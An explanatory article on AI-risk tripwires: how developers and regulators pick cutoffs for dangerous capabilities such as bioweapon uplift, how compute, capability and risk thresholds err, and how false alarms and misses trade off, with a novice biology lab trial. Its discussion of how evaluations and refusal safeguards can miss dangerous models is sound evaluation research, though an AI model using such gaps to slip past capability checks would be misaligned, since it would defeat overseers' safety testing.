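# Tripwire thresholds for AI risk: how cutoffs are chosen, how they err and how they can be tested

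## What a tripwire is and what it stands in for

In AI safety, a tripwire is a threshold that a developer or regulator sets in advance for some sign of danger, together with a response that is required once a model crosses it. In the general form given by *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can both agree to this, because the sceptics expect it to require little of them beyond testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the AI companies that adopted it, and that the marriage gives him financial exposure to both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

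Ideally, developers would define a tripwire threshold by the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so they use a measurable proxy that they hope rises and falls with the danger. This substitution takes several steps, and each can introduce error.

### From a feared harm to a number on a test

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the skill to do this today. He cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and far fewer have both the skill and the wish to use it. A model that advised as well as a human expert would give everyone with access to it an expert adviser. To show the possible scale of the damage, he points to Covid-19, which by one estimate cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. The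 claim that an attacker with an AI adviser could cause comparable damage is an inference, and Karnofsky notes that experts dispute how easily even a trained person could make a biological weapon on a modest budget.

The next step is to translate the harm into a model capability. Karnofsky sets the threshold, the level at which a response is due, at a model whose advice gives a malicious actor a "substantial chance" of success. In his notes, he illustrates this by assuming that the actor has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance is one above 10%. The definition doesn't specify how many people would try, although a 10% success rate would mean far more successful attacks with three hundred attempts a year than with three.

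Then comes the test. The ideal experiment would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without expertise and tell them to produce and release a weapon. One group would have basic equipment, the internet and the model; a control group would have everything except the model. The difference between the groups' success rates would be the model's uplift, the increase in what people can do with it compared with what they could do without it. Nobody can run this experiment, for obvious reasons, so evaluators work with approximations:

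- Participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of making a weapon, using a harmless substitute such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans. Such trials are slow and expensive.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises participants over a chat service. This measures no actual model, but it shows which steps are hard and where advice helps, and the transcripts supply questions for quicker tests.
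- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. In 2024 Karnofsky described simple tests of this sort as the most common approach.

A question set works as a rule-out test. Answering questions is strictly easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that answers badly is very unlikely to manage the harder task. A good score doesn't show that a model can guide a novice, because it may answer textbook questions correctly and still give poor guidance in the lab.

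The score is the only number in the chain that evaluators measure, and even the score depends on how they test the model. A model may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so developers work on capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance in a test. A model may also do well only because it memorised similar tasks during training.

Finally, someone has to choose a cutoff, the test score at which the developer will treat the threshold as reached. In an account that Karnofsky reproduces, Anthropic wrote that when testing its Claude 3 models, it found it difficult to define strict pass or fail criteria with confidence. It therefore set the bar relatively low, so that a pass would lead to discussion with experts and a review of transcripts. It also ran a trial with human participants and found what it believed was a minor uplift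 in accuracy over internet search alone. Deciding how much uplift would have been too much was still a matter of judgement.

If a model triggers the tripwire, Karnofsky's commitment allows the developer to offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. The developer may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

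### Risk, capability and compute

The novice-weapon tripwire is set on a capability, but a threshold can also be set on something closer to the harm or further from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by the quantity they limit.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Older industries use thresholds of this kind. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might cap the rise in the chance that criminals use a given system to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

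A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the models, secure them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

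The easier a measure is to obtain, the less relevant it is to risk. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but compute is a very imperfect proxy for danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Measuring capabilities requires testing the model. Estimating risk also requires knowing how many people want to cause harm, whether they can access the model and how well society can defend itself. That information is split between companies and governments, and there is little data from past incidents.

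Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of the pathways to harm to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed that level, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds in its decisions. One advantage is consistency, since without a common measure of risk a company may unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Another is that writing down the limit before testing makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the tests found is acceptable.

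A company under pressure that cannot change its risk limit can still bias its risk estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. They propose remedies such as outside assessors and separate estimates for each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor produces the final number. They also want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too loose according to its own risk estimate, because the benefits are large or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. That is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that the written limit took away.

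### Measuring the safeguards as well

A tripwire consists of an alarm and a response, and so far only the alarm has involved measurement. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, measure the response too, using two terms from risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for risk, usually a model's score on particular tasks, though it can also come from outside the laboratory, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator is a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work, such as how often attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed.

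Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. When a model reaches the cutoff on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach the cutoff on the control indicator, and development stops until they do. Both cutoffs depend on the risk tolerance, which is the total risk the developer has committed not to exceed. Let *R*(*k*, *c*) be the risk from a model with capability score *k* and safeguards of strength *c*, and let *T* be the tolerance. The safeguards must be strong enough that *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*. Any two of the tolerance, the risk cutoff and the control cutoff therefore determine the third.

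Campos and colleagues give an example that they label fictional. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must hold its weights at a stated security level to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The arithmetic is simple if the function *R* is known, but nobody knows it yet. They suggest asking panels of experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. They concede that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish. Even with rough numbers, their scheme exposes a gap in one-sided tripwires, which is that a developer can respond to every alarm and still respond too weakly.

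### Choosing what to guard against

A developer could attach a tripwire to almost any capability. By late 2024 three companies had published detailed frameworks, none with an explanation of how it had arrived at its list. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria. (He uses "tripwire" for the capability alone, without the response.)

1. The capability connects to a plausible threat. A model that had it, and that people could use widely without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
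2. The safeguards are hard to build. If a cheap and quick measure would do, the developer should just take it now.
3. Without those safeguards the damage could be very high: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

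The damage criterion excludes the most, because Karnofsky counts the harm that remains after society has reacted. AI-assisted fraud, for instance, might fail it, since early losses would push banks to invest in detection before the total grew too large. The criterion includes dollar figures, but applying it still takes judgement because "nontrivial" and "substantial" have no numbers attached. Six candidates passed his screen. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes, and two concern cyberattacks. The others are persuasion at much lower cost and the automation of AI research. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for the cyber candidates than for some of the others, and he acknowledges that no threat model behind any of the six had yet been set out in an in-depth public report.

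The demanding tests in the fourth criterion are what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest evaluations of a capability that someone could, in principle, run within a year or so. For the novice-weapon case, the model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon. For state-level hacking, operators as skilled as those in a middling hacking programme would use the model to attempt top-tier attacks on organisations that had agreed to be targets.

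Limit evals are useful even when nobody runs them, because evaluators can design quicker tests around them. If evaluators can argue that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass a quick test, then failing the quick test implies failing the limit eval. Once models pass the quick tests, only the limit eval is informative. A model that passes it might still be harmless in the world, where conditions differ from a controlled trial. But no harder test is left to settle the matter, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of the dangerous capability and act on it.

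### Thresholds in use in 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key domains. The threshold for known weapons closely resembles Karnofsky's example and applies to systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's planned response includes classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls, bounties for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model weights.

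The entry gives no success rate, budget or time period. Anthropic states that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The published policy thus contains the threshold and the response but largely omits the cutoff between them. Anthropic (2026) also revised the wording of the threshold for novel weapons in May, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, list updated thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research.

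By 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks, and that year sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU sets an exact compute threshold, though compute is only loosely connected to harm. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is much more closely connected to harm but has no public number.

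### The four possible outcomes

Whatever quantity the line sits on, a tripwire can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Model is over the threshold | Model is under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm: the developer strengthens the safeguards in time | False alarm: the developer restricts or delays a model that did not call for it |
| **Silence** | Miss: the model goes out with safeguards too weak for it | Correct silence: the release goes ahead as planned |

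Misses are more likely when testers fail to draw out a model's full capability, and false alarms are more likely when the model has memorised the answers. The two errors rarely do equal harm, which matters a great deal when choosing the cutoff.

Evaluators can see which row of the table they are in, but they cannot directly see the column, and time may not reveal it. A model might be fully able to guide a novice even though no attack ever occurs, because nobody with the motive tries or because companies that sell synthetic DNA refuse the order. Years without a catastrophe would then look like proof of a false alarm, even though the model had been over the capability threshold the whole time.

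## False alarms, misses and the cutoff that balances them

Dangerous and harmless models can get the same test score, so no cutoff will separate them perfectly. Whoever sets the cutoff has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

Doctors and aircraft inspectors face the same choice. Much of the theory they use comes from signal detection, which engineers developed in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise.

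### What moving the cutoff can do

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who measures 25 can't tell from that number alone whether the eye is diseased. If she diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above, she will miss diseased eyes below 30 and raise false alarms for healthy eyes at 30 or above.

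Two rates describe how any such cutoff performs. Sensitivity is the share of models over the threshold that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-alarm rate is the share of models *under* the threshold that set off the alarm anyway. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

Lowering the cutoff reduces misses but increases false alarms, without making the test itself any better. In Swets and colleagues' example of breast cancer screening, radiologists who follow up every case with at least a 5% probability of cancer find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they follow up at 2% instead, they find 95 cancers and wrongly flag 50 healthy women.

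A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms by plotting a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff, from one so strict that the alarm never sounds to one so lenient that it always does. A test no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and more accurate tests give curves that bow further above it. The area under the curve measures this accuracy as the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

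Only a better test reduces both errors. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists working unaided found 67% of cancers at a false-alarm rate of 20%. With a checklist of image features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer, they could find 80% at the same false-alarm rate, or still find 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%. The equivalent for AI evaluators would be to elicit capabilities more thoroughly or use a more realistic task.

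Leaving the cutoff to individual judgement can make verdicts inconsistent. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. The 121 technicians who used ultrasound had false-alarm rates ranging from zero to almost 100%, because nothing controlled how much evidence each of them required. An AI company that has no written cutoff and asks experts to interpret the scores could get similarly inconsistent verdicts.

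### The action point

The best cutoff depends on how much people lose from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability, after the test, that a model is over the threshold. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, meaning everything people lose when a developer restricts or delays a model that didn't need it. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, meaning the extra loss from releasing a dangerous model as planned instead of responding.

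If the developer responds, it makes a mistake only when the model is under the threshold, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. Responding is the cheaper choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the action point. It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 1% when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

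Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, applied this reasoning to medicine, where doctors must often decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the rule as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula as before, with *B* in place of *M* and *H* in place of *F*. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer-security alerts, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donor kidneys. The kidney study assumes that wrongly keeping a kidney in the ordinary allocation sequence is twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so a kidney stays in only if the probability that it belongs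 there is at least two-thirds. The formula gives a low action point only when misses are worse than false alarms.

*M* is easy to get wrong. It covers only the loss that the response would prevent, so if safeguards would stop half the attacks, *M* halves and a low action point roughly doubles. It must also allow for the chance that a dangerous model never leads to a disaster. If releasing such a model would add one percentage point to the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, *M* is $10 billion. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same chance twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event they want to prevent, such as another blood clot. An AI developer would make this mistake by using the discounted $10 billion as *M* when *p* is already the probability of a catastrophe.

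### An invented example

Suppose that 2% of new models are over some threshold. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A false alarm costs $0.1 billion and a miss costs $10 billion, which puts the action point at 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. All these numbers are invented. Among 1,000 such models, the test would give these results:

| | Over the threshold (20) | Under the threshold (980) |
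|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 | 98 |
| **Silence** | 2 | 882 |

Of the 116 alarms, 18 are correct, so a model that triggers an alarm has a 15.5% probability of being over the threshold. Most alarms are false, but the developer should respond to every one because 15.5% is far above the action point. A model that triggers no alarm has a 0.2% probability (2 in 884) of being over the threshold, and the developer can release it as planned.

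Now suppose the evaluators elicit capability badly and sensitivity falls to 40%. The test then misses 12 of the 20 dangerous models, and silence leaves a probability of 1.3%. That is above the action point, so the developer should respond whether the alarm sounds or not, and the test can no longer clear a model. The costs per 1,000 models show how much this matters:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
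|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model as planned | 0 | 20 | $200 billion |
| Respond to every model | 980 | 0 | $98 billion |
| Follow the test with 90% sensitivity | 98 | 2 | $29.8 billion |
| Follow the test with 40% sensitivity | 98 | 12 | $129.8 billion |

Without a test, the developer should respond to every model, since the 2% base rate is above the action point. The good test is valuable because it lets the developer skip the response for 882 harmless models. Following the poor test costs more than responding every time. With these costs and this false-alarm rate, a negative result justifies skipping the response only if the test's sensitivity is above about 56%.

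### Rare dangers and unknown base rates

When a danger is rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms, because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones. Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy, and people commit it when they judge a test by its accuracy alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a luggage detector that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless bags. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that it would have produced five million false alarms for every real bomb. They also describe HIV screening at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees carried the virus. Only 13% of those who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test were infected.

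*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violence, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a test must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for at least half its alarms to be correct. The test in the invented example is only nine times as likely. But requiring half the alarms to be correct is appropriate only when a false alarm is as harmful as a miss. That standard may be too low for locking someone up over a crime they haven't committed, and it is far too high for adding safeguards to a model that might help kill thousands of people.

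Nobody knows the base rate for dangerous AI models. Even for everyday monitoring, researchers have to use a rate measured for something else. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misbehaviour by language models, reports how many flags would be correct at a base rate of 8%. That figure comes from the share of user queries that are malicious, which the researchers acknowledge is not the rate at which models misbehave. No comparable record exists for a threshold that few or no models have crossed.

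A rough range for the base rate can be enough, however. Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits on the probability of disease for deciding when to use a medical test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower limit and treat without testing above the upper one. The result can change the decision only when the probability is between them. If the test itself has no downside, the limits for the invented example with 90% sensitivity are base rates of about 0.1% and 8%. Experts who put the base rate at 0.5% and at 5% would therefore agree on what to do after either result. Someone who puts it at 50% would disagree with them about what to do after silence, because the probability of danger would still be 10%.

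The base rate also changes over time. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers set cutoffs for HIV tests when laboratories used the tests to screen donated blood, then kept those cutoffs when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The same cutoffs applied to groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. AI developers could repeat this error by carrying a cutoff over from one generation of models to the next. As models become more capable, a larger share of them will probably be over the threshold, so a lower score should be enough to trigger a response.

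### Harm that cannot be undone

A developer can release a delayed model later, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied or reverse a pandemic. The formula reflects this difference only in the size of *M*. If a dangerous model added one percentage point to the chance of a loss as large as the $13.8 trillion estimated for Covid-19, *M* would be $138 billion. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the test would need a sensitivity of nearly 97% before a negative result could clear a model, so the original test would no longer be good enough.

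The tolerable miss rate generally shrinks in proportion to the harm a miss would cause. *Removable Defects* (2026) reaches the same result for fatal events and describes the alarm threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". When the potential harm rises, a detector's operators must be able to reset it to accept more false alarms.

Gathering enough evidence can be impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the action-point rule to tests in which evaluators send a model dangerous prompts and count the harmful answers. A regulator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, should accept a clean result only if an acceptable model is at least 100 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce it. If a dangerous model answers harmfully 1% of the time and an acceptable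 one half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a single harmful answer. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.1%, the regulator needs 9,204 prompts, and at 0.01%, 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

These counts assume that each prompt is an independent trial, so they are optimistic for test suites built from a few templates. They also assume a fixed list of prompts. Kaur calculates that a skilled tester could provide the same evidence in a handful of separate attempts if they nearly always get harmful answers from dangerous models and rarely get them from acceptable ones. But the tester would first have to measure their success rate on a model known to be dangerous.

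Some regulators give large accidents more weight than an expected-cost calculation would. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry's limit, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 when deaths rise tenfold, whereas under the action-point formula it would fall by a factor of about 10. A developer could copy the Dutch approach by making *M* grow with the square of the number of deaths, but whether to do so is a value judgement that data can't settle.

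### Who bears the costs

In medicine, the same patient usually bears the harms of both unnecessary treatment and untreated disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues can therefore add a weight for how much the patient minds each harm. With AI, the developer bears much of the burden of a false alarm, while most victims of a miss would have no connection to the developer.

This can reverse the decision. Suppose in the invented example the developer would bear the whole $0.1 billion cost of a false alarm but only $0.5 billion of the $10 billion cost of a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its private action point would be 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%, while society's would still be 1%. After an alarm, the probability is only 15.5%, so a developer that considered only its own losses would ignore every alarm.

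Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and misses as a value judgement and argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to make it. That seems right where the harm falls on people outside the company, but regulators have incentives of their own. If the public blames an agency for a disaster but never notices when a useful model arrives a year late, the agency will tend to set the cutoff too low.

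### Fixing the miss rate first

Evaluators can choose a cutoff without estimating how much harm either error would do. In an approach named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, they set a maximum acceptable rate for one error and then make the other as rare as the test allows. Swets and colleagues describe the version that caps false alarms and consider it suitable when someone can say that, for example, a 10% rate is acceptable but anything higher is not. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which covers software that monitors a language model's output, also focuses on the risk of false alarms. Capping misses makes more sense when the potential harm is catastrophic.

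This method is attractive because nobody needs to know the base rate or agree on how much harm a pandemic would do. An outsider can also check the result by running the test on models known to be dangerous, if any exist, and counting the misses.

xAI has used a cap of this kind for its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's criterion for deployment, which is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The quoted criterion sets no limit on refusals of harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would pass. xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark, which leaves room to set the result aside.

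If buyers of a warning system set requirements for only one kind of error, the other kind can become a serious problem, as it did in aviation. According to Swets and colleagues, purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded high sensitivity and didn't mention false alarms, and manufacturers built what they asked for. The systems produced so many false warnings that officials worried pilots would stop responding quickly, and the Federal Aviation Administration at one point ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices.

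A cap on the miss rate can be expensive even when evaluators meet it honestly. Take the two mammography cutoffs from earlier, with sensitivities of 80% and 95% and false-alarm rates of 20% and 50%, and apply them to the invented AI costs. A rule that allowed at most 5% misses would require the lenient cutoff. At a base rate of 2%, that rule would not raise the total cost, because the strict cutoff costs about $60 billion per 1,000 models and the lenient one about $59 billion. At a base rate of 0.5%, the strict cutoff costs $30 billion and the lenient one $52 billion, slightly more than the $50 billion cost of having no tripwire. A regulator who prefers a cap because nobody knows the base rate still implicitly assumes one. It would be better to calculate the cap from a plausible range of base rates and costs, publish those assumptions, and hold developers to the cap until the assumptions change.

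### Precaution and the price of delay

The argument for precaution is that a false alarm usually wastes a limited amount of money and time, while a miss could cause catastrophic harm with no clear upper limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend leaving more room for error when the harm is larger and harder to reverse. Developers' incentives are another reason for caution, because a company that makes its own estimates has reason to exaggerate the losses from delay and play down the harm from a miss.

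But people may also underestimate the harm of delay. Maritime regulators, for example, have used company revenue to estimate an activity's benefit to society, but Koessler and colleagues point out that for AI this would leave out many benefits, including fundamental scientific advances. If a withheld model would have helped researchers find a drug sooner, some patients will die waiting for it, and those deaths count toward *F* just as the victims of an attack count toward *M*.

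The argument extends even to human extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI gives people more time to make it safe, but also leaves them facing other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, for longer without its help. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk if AI is the larger danger and to increase it if the other dangers are larger. This is a theoretical argument about when superintelligence arrives, and it has little bearing on holding back one product for a few months. But it shows that treating *M* as infinite doesn't settle where to set the cutoff, since a long enough delay could carry a risk of extinction too.

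A developer can reduce the disagreement by choosing cheaper responses. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set a separate threshold for each possible action. Suppose that in the invented example an extra safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent the same loss as a delay. The safeguard's action point is 0.1%, so the developer should add it even after a clean test, when the probability is still 0.2%. Withholding the model at a cost of $1 billion has an action point of 9%, and an alarm would justify that too if nothing cheaper would work.

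The two sides can also disagree widely about *F* and still agree on what to do. If a miss costs $10 billion, the developer should follow the 90% test whenever a false alarm costs between about $23 million and $1.8 billion. Disagreement about *M* is harder to set aside. If a false alarm costs $100 million, passing this test can clear a model only if a miss costs less than about $44 billion. Someone who expects a larger loss should not rely on the test, even if the model passes cleanly.

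## How measured proxies mislead in both directions

A tripwire's error rates depend on how closely its test tracks the danger, which psychologists call the test's construct validity. A test can be precise without having high construct validity. For example, a developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run almost exactly and still learn little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A trial in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help measures that danger much more directly, but a trial of affordable size gives only an imprecise result.

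EU lawmakers wrote in a recital to the AI Act (an explanatory passage that precedes the rules, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. However, the only number in the Act's rule on systemic risk is an amount of training compute.

### What a compute threshold catches and lets through

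Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, a model that crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so a model below the threshold may still face the extra duties. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary.

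Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. But the link is loose enough that a compute threshold can err in both directions. In a survey with data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that 33 publicly disclosed models had reached 10^25 operations. It treated the original GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, as one of the weaker models over that line. It placed o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, probably under the line. Yet o4-mini was one of the models with strong biology scores that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) picked for the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A tripwire based only on 10^25 operations would therefore catch the original GPT-4 but probably miss o4-mini.

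Outsiders can't estimate a model's compute precisely either. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had crossed the threshold. Where developers published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would also be circular for a regulator to use, because it infers compute from capability when compute is supposed to predict capability.

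More compute doesn't always mean a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, although it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. The reason is a change in how developers split compute between pre-training and post-training. A model learns from an enormous body of text in pre-training, then gets further training in post-training, for example on problems that it has to reason through. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques made post-training so productive that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now achieve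 what used to take $200 million and $2 million.

A saving of that size could put a model below the EU's threshold. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train. A model that matched it with that saving would need about 7 × 10^24, so the law would not presume that it had high-impact capabilities. This model is hypothetical, not GPT-5, and Epoch warns that the saving depends on the benchmark. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for its next flagship model.

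Even an exact count depends on what the developer includes. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took *more* compute to develop than GPT-4.5. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it isn't clear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small model's total.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that compute might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that EU policymakers were considering changes after the Chinese app DeepSeek emerged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The July text still has the original figure.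 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

Raising the threshold would exempt many harmless models, but it would also miss more of the small, efficient models that are dangerous. To reduce both errors, a regulator needs an indicator that tracks the danger more closely.

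### A trial close to the danger

Hong and colleagues tried to measure uplift directly. Between June and August 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

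The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

So few people finished that chance could hide a sizeable effect, so the result doesn't show that the models gave no help. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to success rates of about 1.6% to about 17% for people using the models. The data are therefore compatible with the models hindering novices, but also with the models lifting them past the 10% that Karnofsky used to illustrate a "substantial chance" of success. The trial's tasks were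 easier than a real attack, so the comparison with his 10% only shows how wide the interval is.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A developer that treated a statistically significant result as the alarm would have missed a doubling almost two times in three.

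The finer measurements favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the planned one. But it fits the step-by-step results, and together they suggest that the AI models gave a modest benefit and probably not a large one.

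That conclusion applies to novices using models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out risk from models released since. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial. The researchers consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over the trial.

### Why a reading can be too low

Evaluators can underrate a model by using it badly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 novices to work on difficult biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best performance the models could give.

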